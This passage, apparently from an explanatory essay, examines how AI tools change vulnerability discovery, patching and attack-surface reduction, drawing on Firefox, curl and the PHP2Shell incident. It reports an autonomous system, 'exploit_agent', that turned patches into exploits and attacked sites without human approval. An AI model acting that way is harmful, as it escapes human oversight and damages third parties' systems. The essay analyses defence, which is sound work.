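Duplicates now seem much more common, although nobody has published a comparable figure for 2026. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, maintainers sometimes receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row. One of them is Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic across servers. He sees no point in keeping a flaw secret while developers prepare a fix if widely available tools can find it again the next day. PHP2Shell, a flaw in software for the web language PHP, was also independently discovered more than once.

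In his slides for a talk in October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer program curl, attributes these duplicates to several people running the same tools. The duplicates are therefore not a sign that few flaws are left. The fish-counting method assumes that searchers are independent, so it doesn't apply to people who use the same model on the same code. Unit 42's trial showed that different models still find largely separate flaws.

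Duplicate reports show that the flaws one popular tool can find are quickly becoming common knowledge. This hurts attackers who relied on keeping one of those flaws secret, because somebody will soon report it. It also hurts users who install fixes slowly.

### Firefox

Mozilla claimed that "the defects are finite" as the number it was fixing rose sharply. It patched 258 flaws in Firefox in all of 2025, according to Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken*. It fixed 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

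Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains where the 423 flaws came from. Mythos Preview found the 271 already mentioned, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview but went into other releases, another third came from other AI models, and the rest came from older methods such as fuzzing. That last group, about 37 flaws, was larger than the total for a typical month in 2025. So the rise is partly due to the team paying far more attention to security. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

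Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It gives the high rating to flaws that show signs of memory corruption, without checking whether they could be exploited. One flaw had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20, and people had been fuzzing and reviewing Firefox for much of that time.

The same post gives a good example of flaws running out. Researchers had reported several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by altering the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their default behaviour. Mozilla made the templates in the browser's privileged process unchangeable by default instead of fixing each flaw separately. This removed the whole group of flaws, including any that nobody had found yet. The AI's search records show that it tried this route many times and failed.

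Mozilla also wrote that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and it has since fixed 167 flaws in Firefox 159, released on 27 October. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* warns against comparing this count with the number of entries in older announcements. Mozilla used to put many internally found memory-safety bugs under one public identifier, but *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that it now publishes a separate announcement for each.

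It is fairer to compare the 167 with Mozilla's count for April, which was of individual bugs. Firefox 159 came out only two weeks after the previous version, so if it was typical, Mozilla was still fixing more than 300 flaws a month half a year after the first large Mythos scan. That is lower than in April but more than ten times the rate in 2025. But one release is a small sample, and some of the flaws may have been new.

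OpenAI reported 41 of the 167 flaws and credited 34 of them to its security agent, Codex Security. Mozilla rated all 41 as high severity. The announcement for the previous version credited the agent with none. So another company quickly found dozens of serious flaws in code that Mozilla had been scanning for months.

### curl

curl seems at first to show the opposite. It transfers data in phones, cars and servers, and its developers think it has perhaps thirty billion installations. By October 2025 they had worked through 809 possible problems reported by two AI tools, and had confirmed and fixed about 15 percent. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* newsletter of October 17, 2025 judged that the easy fixes were mostly done and that returns were diminishing.

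The first scan with Mythos, in May 2026, appeared to confirm this. It covered 178,000 lines and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, called the excitement about Mythos mainly marketing. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and he thought it natural that a later tool would find less.

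The number of fixes over the following months suggests that curl was not nearly free of flaws. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record. The oldest dated from March 2001, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*. When the developers had confirmed 11 new vulnerabilities, Stenberg said that people had found them with AI tools but not with Mythos, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden*. The next release fixed nine, even though curl had refused all vulnerability reports in July to give its maintainers a rest. Another 22 fixes came in October.

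On the day Stenberg wrote about the Mythos scan, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities. By mid-October it had published 49 more, only one of which the scan had reported. Some of the others may have entered the code after the scan, but the most serious was already there. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced this flaw as the first high-severity one since 2023. *curl 8.23.0* (Programmez!, 2026) reports that it affected versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, so it was in the code in May and Mythos missed it.

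The single finding was therefore a poor measure of how many flaws curl had left, and it may even have helped to expose more. AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis and found six of the 18 flaws fixed in June, says that Stenberg's post on the Mythos scan set off a wave of research. When more people look for flaws, more are reported, whether the number left in the code is growing or shrinking.

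In November curl received the results of another scan, from a free service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. The scan reported 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all low. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The fix suggested for the remaining one would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

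Stenberg found most of these problems theoretical, since no user had ever run into them, and he is considering leaving the service if future results are as trivial. We'd expect results like these if searchers had already removed the more serious flaws. But curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. The project had also fixed the high-severity flaw only three weeks before the scan arrived.

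A better test would repeat the same search with the same model and budget to see whether it finds fewer flaws each time. Otherwise, a better model or a larger budget could hide a fall in the number of flaws left. Anthropic's service scans projects repeatedly, so its results could provide this comparison if Anthropic published the model and budget for each scan.

### Fewer flaws in new code

The serious curl flaw was also fairly new, having arrived with version 8.12.0 in early 2025. Even if curl's developers had removed every flaw in 2024, the software would have had a dangerous one again within months. They merge about ten changes to its code every day.

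The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program frees a block of memory but keeps using it. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, describes this as a classic problem of languages such as C, which leave memory management to the programmer. Use-after-frees made up 97 of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159. A memory-safe language prevents nearly all of them by checking how a program uses memory, either before or while it runs. For the clinic supplier, using one would lower the number of flaws that programmers add each month.

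Google has the best evidence that this works on a large scale. Around 2019 it began writing much of the new code for its Android phone system in memory-safe languages, including Rust, while leaving most of the old code alone. Memory-safety errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). The yearly number of these errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share didn't shrink only because other flaws multiplied.

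In *Rust in Android* (2025), Google reported that the share had dropped below 20 percent. It had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust and caught it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. The comparison somewhat favors Rust, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to examine it. But even if they had missed 99 out of every 100 such flaws in the Rust code, it would still have about a fiftieth as many per line as the C and C++ code.

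Google could leave its old code alone because flaws in it become rarer as people find and fix them. It estimated that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Google therefore got most of the benefit by changing how programmers wrote new code, without the enormous cost of rewriting the old code.

AI makes that reasoning less reliable. The estimate counts flaws that people had reported, and old code may have seemed to have few left because human searchers had already found all they could. In 2026, AI tools found flaws in Firefox and curl that were 15 to 25 years old. A company that left its old C code alone because of that estimate may have more flaws in it than it thought.

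Memory-safe languages also don't prevent other kinds of flaw. The clinic's upload page would have the same mistake if it were written in Rust, and most of the flaws Unit 42 found were in projects written in languages that prevent most memory errors. Mozilla, which helped to create Rust, says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++ code, particularly since Rust would prevent only some kinds of flaw.

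### Flaws in AI-written code

AI can also increase the number of new flaws, by writing insecure code or just by writing much more code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, complete 89 programming tasks in which a security mistake was possible. About 40 percent of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 such tasks, and 45 percent of the results had a security flaw. Newer models were better at writing code that worked, but their code was not much more secure.

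The researchers chose tasks where mistakes are likely, so neither figure is an error rate for ordinary programming. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws. The models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Neither study included a matching group of human programmers, so they can't show whether AI adds more flaws per line than people do.

As of April 2026, Schneier thought AI-written programs were generally full of vulnerabilities. He blamed both the models and the people who use them to write programs without understanding security. He thought learning from huge amounts of insecure code had made the models worse at writing secure code, but he expected them to improve, partly because tools that find flaws can also help train models to avoid them.

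The volume of code may matter more than its quality. If AI lets the clinic's supplier write three times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the program gains 30 flaws a month instead of 10. If the testers still remove 5 percent of the existing flaws each month, the total settles at 600 instead of 200.

The supplier can get back to 200 if it catches two-thirds of the new flaws before release. Some projects are already trying to do this. curl uses AI tools alongside human reviewers to check proposed changes, and Stenberg says its code would be worse without the tools. Mozilla plans to have its AI system scan each change to Firefox as it arrives. Defenders have an advantage before release, because attackers generally can't search code that hasn't been published. Open-source projects such as curl and Firefox have less of this advantage, since anyone can read their changes before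 release.

Mozilla's argument that people can find every defect assumes that Firefox stays modular enough for people to understand. A footnote to its April post warns that AI-written code could become too complex for that. The difficulty of finding bugs might then grow as fast as the tools for finding them improve, or faster.

Large projects at least have people whose job is to look for flaws. If a clinic's technician asks an AI model to write a program that sends appointment reminders, probably nobody will check it. Attackers may never see its code, and the clinic may use it for only a few weeks. But Schneier expects many such programs to stay on networks for a long time, and some people will upload theirs to shared libraries, where attackers can download and study them.

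## The race between patches and attacks

Finding a flaw first doesn't help a defender until the fix is running on the affected machines. Suppose a researcher finds the clinic's upload flaw on 1 March and reports it to the supplier a week later. The supplier has received dozens of AI-written reports that month, most of them worthless, and nobody opens this one until 22 March. A programmer writes a fix in an afternoon, but it stops doctors from opening older photographs, and a working version isn't ready until 12 April. Most of the four hundred other clinics install it within six weeks, but the clinic that lost its technician never does.

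For the first 42 days, secrecy protects the clinics, because an attacker has to find the flaw independently or hear about it. The patch window opens on 12 April, and from then on a clinic is safe only if it has installed the fix. AI can shorten the researcher's search and the afternoon of programming, but most of the delay comes from an unread inbox and from clinics that are slow to update a working service.

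### What a published fix reveals

Anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one. In the clinic's case, only a few lines differ, and a reader can guess from them what was wrong. If the supplier publishes only the compiled program, an attacker can compare the compiled versions instead.

Finding the flaw that a patch fixes takes far less searching than finding a zero-day. At the rate Cloudflare's engineers estimated, an ordinary coding agent needs about a thousand sessions to cover a 100,000-line repository, and it may find nothing. A ten-line patch and the code around it fit into one session, and the attacker knows that a flaw is there. The attacker also has a good test, because a correct exploit works on the old version and fails on the new one.

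In November 2026 Google reported the first system it had seen turn security fixes into attacks "without a human in the loop". Google's researchers found the system, which they call exploit_agent, on a server left open to the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. The system ran day and night, comparing popular website software before and after each security fix to work out what had been repaired. It then wrote an attack and launched it at sites still running the old version, without waiting for approval. The server also held stolen data and password-guessing scripts, so the data may not have come from attacks built on patches.

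In August, researchers used AI to write working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a system that offices use to manage printers, within a day of the flaws' disclosure. By the fourth day, an attacker was attacking hundreds of organisations. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that this attacker used hundreds of AI agents, ran code on a first victim's server in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

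Google notes that these tools give up stealth for speed. They generate traffic that investigators can spot, and they sometimes try to attack targets that don't exist. A security team that watches its network may notice an attack, but it has little time to respond. The FBI found that some attackers using ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit, went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level control in under three hours.

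### How fast each side moves

Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, estimates the average time from the release of a fix to the first attack on the flaw. The estimate for 2018 was 63 days (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the latest estimate as minus seven days, which means that attacks began, on average, a week before the fix was released.

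A negative average can hide very different cases. If attackers used half of the flaws 30 days before the fix and the other half 16 days after it, the average would be minus seven days. Faster installation would help only against the later attacks. The average also covers only exploited flaws.

Meanwhile, organisations have become slower to install patches. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that the median time they took to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to SecurityWeek (2026). The median presumably leaves out flaws that nobody finished patching, in which case the typical delay is longer than 43 days. Organisations patched only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median organisation also had 50 percent more of these flaws to patch.

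Mandiant records the first attack on anyone, and most organisations are attacked later or not at all. The two figures therefore can't be added together to conclude that organisations are exposed for 50 days.

AI explains little of the change up to 2025. Verizon's study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that exploited flaws began 31 percent of breaches in that period, overtaking stolen passwords as the most common way in. Verizon's researchers attributed this more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Mandiant likewise did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI".

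The rise was faster in 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises a September report by Google's threat researchers, who found that the number of flaws published each month doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. They saw attackers exploit only one in 431 of the flaws published that year. They counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

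Google Cloud counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. If the totals above include zero-days, exploited n-days rose more steeply, from about 2.6 a month to 6.6. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into attacks. A steeper rise in n-days would be consistent with this but wouldn't prove it.

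Attackers can quickly exploit flaws that defenders find with AI. An AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group exploited it within four days of its publication, and five more did so within seven.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from the security company VulnCheck, which found that attackers had used about 1 percent of the flaws discovered with AI. VulnCheck thinks the models so far help software makers more than attackers. Its 1 percent isn't comparable with Google's 0.23 percent, because the two companies evidently count differently. VulnCheck identified nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 alone. Such counts also give a flaw in one company's product the same weight as a flaw in most of the world's websites.

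### PHP2Shell

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a web server without a password. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) explains that if PHP ran out of memory while preparing its internal data for a request, its clean-up code could treat the half-finished data as valid. The other flaw could cause PHP to keep using data from an earlier request after releasing the memory that held it.

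Two years earlier, in 2024, a PHP developer had noticed signs of the out-of-memory flaw while fixing problems from a security audit, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). Nobody knew how to attack it, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to third-party extensions. The maintainers didn't reach a consensus and gave priority to clearer problems. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

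On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack that used the same underlying mistake. OpenAI independently reported it the same day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another route on 24 August. Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an OpenAI programme, though, and Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) lists the same model among Wiz's tools. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says that a person at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

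According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a Wiz researcher told WIRED that the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Many organisations keep lists of flaws they have set aside for that reason. A better AI model can turn some of these known flaws into emergencies by making them exploitable.

The repair took 71 days from Calif's report. It changed nearly 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of code, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Discovers Critical Security Flaw Affecting Technology Behind 70% Of All Websites* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The maintainers kept the repair secret and planned to release it on 22 October. The table shows what happened instead, using the PHP Foundation's timeline from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) and Amazon's observations quoted in Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic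 Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the fix and brings its release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of a working attack by mistake |
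| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first demonstration exploits |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes builds that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

Chainguard had received the fix in advance so that its users could update at the official time. The PHP Foundation said Chainguard's early release gave attackers more than six hours to study the fix before most owners could install it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, Chainguard's chief executive replied that he had talked to several other researchers first and had released the fix to everyone, not just to customers.

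Amazon doesn't know how the 17 October attacker learned of the flaw. One of the many people who had the details may have leaked them. The attacker could also plausibly have found the flaw independently, since three teams had reported it within two weeks in August. In that case, tighter secrecy would not have stopped that attempt.

In the ten hours before the announcement, Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws. It saw tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. About nine hours before the release, Cloudflare had switched on rules that block known forms of the attack before they reach a customer's website. In the UK, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution.

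Few of those attempts seem to have succeeded. An attacker who wanted full control of a server needed to know its exact version and build of PHP. About three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought people had overstated the threat. More break-ins may still come to light, because one variant of the attack could read passwords and keys from a server's memory without leaving a program behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes the most serious known case, in which an attacker entered a US government-affiliated network through firewalls that run PHP. The attacker decrypted a stored password, which patching the firewall would not invalidate, and used it to list the network's user accounts, then tried passwords on all of them.

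By 19 November, more than half of the roughly 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix, according to data from the internet-scanning company Censys cited in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). PHP fixed 18 more flaws that day. TecAdmin's *PHP Security Advisory Nov 2026* (2026) traces one of them, rated critical, to an incomplete fix in October.

### When flaws arrive faster than fixes

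PHP's maintainers were also handling other reports while they worked on this repair. From July they published 15 vulnerabilities and reviewed more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of several bug-reporting programmes to similar backlogs.

Suppose a team can fix 50 flaws a week and receives reports of 40. If AI tools raise the number of reports to 80, the backlog grows by 30 a week and passes 1,500 within a year. A flaw reported at the end of that year waits about 31 weeks if the team works in order of arrival.

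Delays increase even before the team falls behind, because flaws arrive irregularly. In the simplest queueing model, a flaw takes 1/(μ − λ) weeks on average from report to fix, where μ is the number of flaws the team can close in a week and λ is the number that arrive. If the team can close 50 flaws a week and 40 arrive, the average is a tenth of a week, or about 17 hours. If 49 arrive, it is a week.

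Even if AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, attackers can exploit more flaws in the same amount of time. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models open flaws as a queue that each flaw leaves when somebody patches or exploits it. In the paper's example, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them. When everything runs four times as fast, including the arrival of flaws, attackers exploit 8.24 per unit of time. If everything except patching speeds up, they exploit 13.23.

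Attackers exploit about 41 percent of the flaws both before and after the equal speed-up, so the fourfold rise in the total comes from the assumption that four times as many flaws arrive. When patching stays slow, the share rises to 66 percent. If AI sped up patching and attacks but not arrivals, the defenders in this example could patch 10 flaws for every 5 that arrived. Elsewhere in the paper, attackers exploit only 0.29 percent of flaws when a team has twice the capacity it needs.

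Yun and colleagues give all flaws equal priority, although a real team would try to fix the dangerous ones first. They examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long repair times were much more common than a simple model predicts. A project's average repair time can therefore look good while a few flaws stay open for years.

The number of new vulnerability reports may not stay high. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, distinguishes a burst of reports, as AI finds the flaws already in existing code, from the steady flow that new code brings. A team can eventually clear the backlog from a burst, but if the steady flow exceeds its capacity, it never catches up. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects a "critical window of risk" while the industry hardens existing software,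 after which code will be harder to exploit than ever. deSouza runs Google's security products business, so he has a commercial interest in both predictions.

Faghani assumes that an overloaded team also gets worse at picking out dangerous flaws. The paper simulates 260 connected systems in which AI has multiplied the discovery of flaws by eight. Doubling the capacity to fix flaws gave a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which says that weaker connections can do more than faster fixing in networks built around a few hubs, the kind simulated here. The inputs are synthetic, so the scores don't measure risk in a real network.

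In a model by Cosandal and colleagues, each attacker attracts others, so the number of attackers grows while a flaw stays open. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws and than the patching team's spare capacity allows it to clear them. If the number of attackers grows by about 10 percent a day, defenders must on average discover a flaw within ten days of its creation and patch it within ten more. If they take longer, a few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average becomes infinite.

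Real attackers are limited in number, and the average is no longer infinite in the paper's other model, where attackers gradually lose interest. The model with the infinite average is still useful for showing that speeding up one stage can't make up for a slow one. In one of its examples, AI strengthens attackers and defenders by the same factor. The defenders patch fast enough, but attackers multiply faster than the defenders discover flaws.

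Google's low exploitation rate suggests that teams could cope by prioritising better. If attackers use one flaw in 431, a team that receives 80 a week would need to rush a fix about once every five weeks. But it is hard to recognise which flaw is urgent, as the PHP maintainers' decision in 2024 illustrates.

### Automatic updates and AI-written patches

Automatic updates remove the delay caused by owners who forget or put off installing a fix. A device that checks for updates once a day installs a fix, on average, 12 hours after its release. That would have been soon enough for the BeyondTrust flaw, which attackers took days to exploit, but an attacker who needs only a few hours will still reach many devices before they update. India's cyber-security agency asks organisations to fix exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible.

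Servers are harder to update automatically than phones. An update can interrupt a service that other systems depend on, and many organisations won't accept that. Websites on shared servers had to wait for the hosting company to update PHP. Some teams couldn't tell whether they were safe afterwards, because their servers reported unreliable version numbers. Automatic updates also require trust in the publisher, since a device will install a malicious release just as promptly.

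AI can speed up the earlier stage of writing the fix. But when two general-purpose agents wrote patches for flaws DARPA had planted, reviewers rejected about two in five, even though the patches had passed every automatic check. A wrong patch can be worse than none, because it points attackers to a flaw that is still open.

Suppose the team that closes 50 flaws a week spends six hours writing each fix and two hours checking it, for a total of 400 hours a week. If AI wrote every fix correctly, the team would only have to check them and could handle 200 flaws a week. If 40 percent of the fixes are wrong and the team has to redo those by hand at eight hours each, each flaw takes 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 hours on average, and the team closes about 77 a week. If 80 new flaws arrive each week, its backlog still grows by about three a week. Halving the error rate would raise its capacity to about 111 flaws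 a week. These figures assume that reviewers catch every mistake.

Patches written by people fail too, as PHP's incomplete October fix shows. AI can help test them, and Wiz used it to test PHP's patches before the release. PHP's maintainers used AI tools to check reports and reproduce attacks, but left decisions about fixes to people.

### Machines that never get the fix

A device gets no new patches once its maker stops issuing them. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said most of the French supermarket systems that failed in cyberattacks in October were older models that no longer received patches.

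Maintained software has the same problem when its owners stay on old versions. At the time of PHP2Shell, 73 percent of PHP installations online ran versions that the project no longer supported. The maintainers provided only minimal source code changes for these versions, and somebody then had to build them into each installation. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Information Age that such servers "will be targets for a long time" (*Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*). He added that PHP also runs inside network appliances and other devices, whose owners may not know it is there.

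Machines that never get patched stay vulnerable, and they can become less safe when defenders get better at finding flaws. PHP2Shell affects versions back to PHP 5.4, which is more than ten years old, so attackers could use the patch for current versions to see where to look in the old ones. An owner who can't replace such a machine can still take it off the internet or restrict what it can reach.

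## Reducing the attack surface and isolating what remains

Taking an unpatchable machine off the internet, deleting an unused feature, and keeping a program away from files it doesn't need all improve security even if nobody knows which flaws the software has. An attacker with a better AI model may find flaws that every defender has missed, but can't exploit a flaw in deleted code and gains little from one in a program that can't access anything valuable.

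### Measuring an attack surface

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing) proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) turned this idea into a formal measure with three totals: methods, which are the functions that take in data from outside or send it out; channels, such as network ports; and stored data, such as files, through which an outsider can pass data to the program or get data from it.

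An item's score is its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. An earlier report, *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007), gives example values. A function's damage potential is 5 if it runs as root, the account with full control of the machine, and 3 if it runs as an ordinary user. The effort is 1 if anyone can call the function and 3 if the attacker must log in first. A root function that anyone can call therefore scores 5, while an ordinary user's function that requires a login scores 1.

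The table applies these weights to an invented version of the clinic's server. The supplier deletes the search box and an old file-transfer service, which removes four functions, one port and four files. The supplier also stops running the remaining functions as root.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Functions anyone can call | 12 × 5/1 = 60 | 8 × 3/1 = 24 |
| Functions behind a login | 18 × 5/3 = 30 | 18 × 3/3 = 18 |
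| Total for methods | 90 | 42 |
| Total for channels | 3 ports = 3 | 2 ports = 2 |
| Total for data | 10 open files and 15 root-only files = 10 + 15/5 = 13 | 6 open files and 15 root-only files = 6 + 15/5 = 9 |

Deleting the four functions lowers the total for methods from 90 to 70, and reducing the privileges of the rest lowers it to 42.

Comparisons of real systems' attack surfaces don't always have a clear winner. Manadhata and colleagues compared two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. Cyrus has the smaller total for methods, at 384. The report lists 522 for Courier, although the counts and weights it gives add up to about 474. But Cyrus opens one more port, which lets users edit their mail filters, so its total for channels is 3.25 and Courier's is 2.25. An owner has to decide whether methods or channels matter more.

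The weights are also a matter of judgement. When the researchers compared two file-transfer servers, widening the gap between the weights for different privilege levels changed which server had the larger total for methods. The metric ignores code quality too, so fixing the clinic's upload flaw would not change any number in the table. Manadhata and colleagues checked the steps of their method with a survey of 20 system administrators and two years of Microsoft security bulletins. These checks support their choice of factors, but don't show that halving the score halves the number of break-ins.

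### Switching off services

The easiest way to reduce the attack surface is to turn off features nobody uses. Firefox 1.5 and Firefox 2.0 both contained a memory-safety error in their code for SSL 2, an old encryption protocol. *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications* (Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, 2008) reports that attacks on the flaw did not work against Firefox 2.0 because its developers had reduced its attack surface. Some versions of Windows were unaffected by the Sasser, Zotob and Nachi worms for the same reason. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal.

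Removing a feature reduces the attack surface, but the loss to users is hard to judge when their needs differ. *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate* (2017) offers a way to judge it for 74 browser features available to websites, by comparing the number of sites that need each feature with the published vulnerabilities, lines of code and academic attacks connected to it.

Switching off a feature leaves its code in place. A later update or a careless technician can turn the feature on again, and an attacker already inside the system may be able to run the code.

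### Removing unused code

Deleting the code, which researchers call debloating, avoids that risk. In *Less is More*, Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019) tried it on four PHP web applications, including WordPress. They recorded which code ran while scripts followed online tutorials, crawled the pages, clicked at random and sent malicious input. Then they deleted every function that had not run. The applications shrank by 46.8 percent on average, and up to 60 percent of the known vulnerabilities they had located in the code disappeared.

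Much of the deleted code came from outside packages. The database tool phpMyAdmin used 45 of them, and 38 disappeared completely, according to the researchers' slides. Such packages can bring in flaws through features the application never uses. For example, the web framework Symfony had a flaw in its support for an outdated type of request header. Symfony's developers had taken the faulty lines from another framework, and Drupal, a program for running websites, was vulnerable because it used parts of Symfony.

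Recording which code runs slows the server down. *Minimalist*, a tool that analyses the code without running it, avoids this but removes less code. It cut the size of four PHP applications by 18 percent on average and removed 38 percent of 45 known vulnerabilities.

Automatic tools also delete code that a program needs. In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) trimmed 11 programs by hand and compared the results with those of automatic tools. They found that the web server nginx needs only 44 percent of its 80,000 lines to serve fixed pages. Tools that rely on recorded runs removed up to 94 percent of the code that should have stayed. They often deleted error handling, which tests rarely trigger, and sometimes the code that stops simultaneous tasks from interfering with each other. Such deletions can create new exploitable flaws.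 Tools that analysed the code without running it were safer, but in some cases kept every function they should have removed.

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) tested ten tools, which produced a passable version of medium and complex programs only 22 percent of the time and typically didn't improve security significantly. The web studies show that unused code contains many flaws, but these other tests show that tools can't yet reliably identify unused code.

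Trimming by hand worked well. Two people trimmed each program independently and agreed closely on what to keep, but the work was slow. AI agents might make it much faster, though someone would have to check their deletions as carefully as their patches. Trimming would not remove the clinic's upload flaw, because patients use the upload page every day.

### Narrowing privileges

A program that can't be removed can often run with fewer permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system should be able to do only what its task requires. If the clinic's upload page can write only to the photograph folder, an upload aimed at the service's own files fails, even though the flaw is still there.

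In Courier, 56 functions run as root before anyone logs in, and they account for 280 of the 474 points for methods. Running them as an ordinary user would cut their points to 168 and the methods total by about a quarter, without deleting any code.

Somebody has to work out which permissions each part of a system needs. Granting too many leaves little protection, but a part with too few stops working, perhaps months later when a doctor first uses a rare function. Peisert, Talbot and Bishop (2012), in *Turtles All The Way Down*, warn that least privilege must not force people to take extreme measures to do their work. Administrators who find these restrictions inconvenient often switch them off.

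### Filtering system calls

A program makes a system call to ask the operating system's kernel to open a file or send data. A filter lists the calls a program may make and blocks the rest. This limits what an attacker can do after taking over the program. It also cuts off access to much of the kernel, so the attacker can't exploit flaws in the code behind the blocked calls.

Several tools work out the list automatically. *SoK: Software Debloating Landscape and Future Directions* (2024), a review, lists Confine, SPEAKER and temporal specialization as tools that mainly reduce system calls rather than code. A server needs some calls only while it starts up, so temporal specialization can make the filter stricter afterwards.

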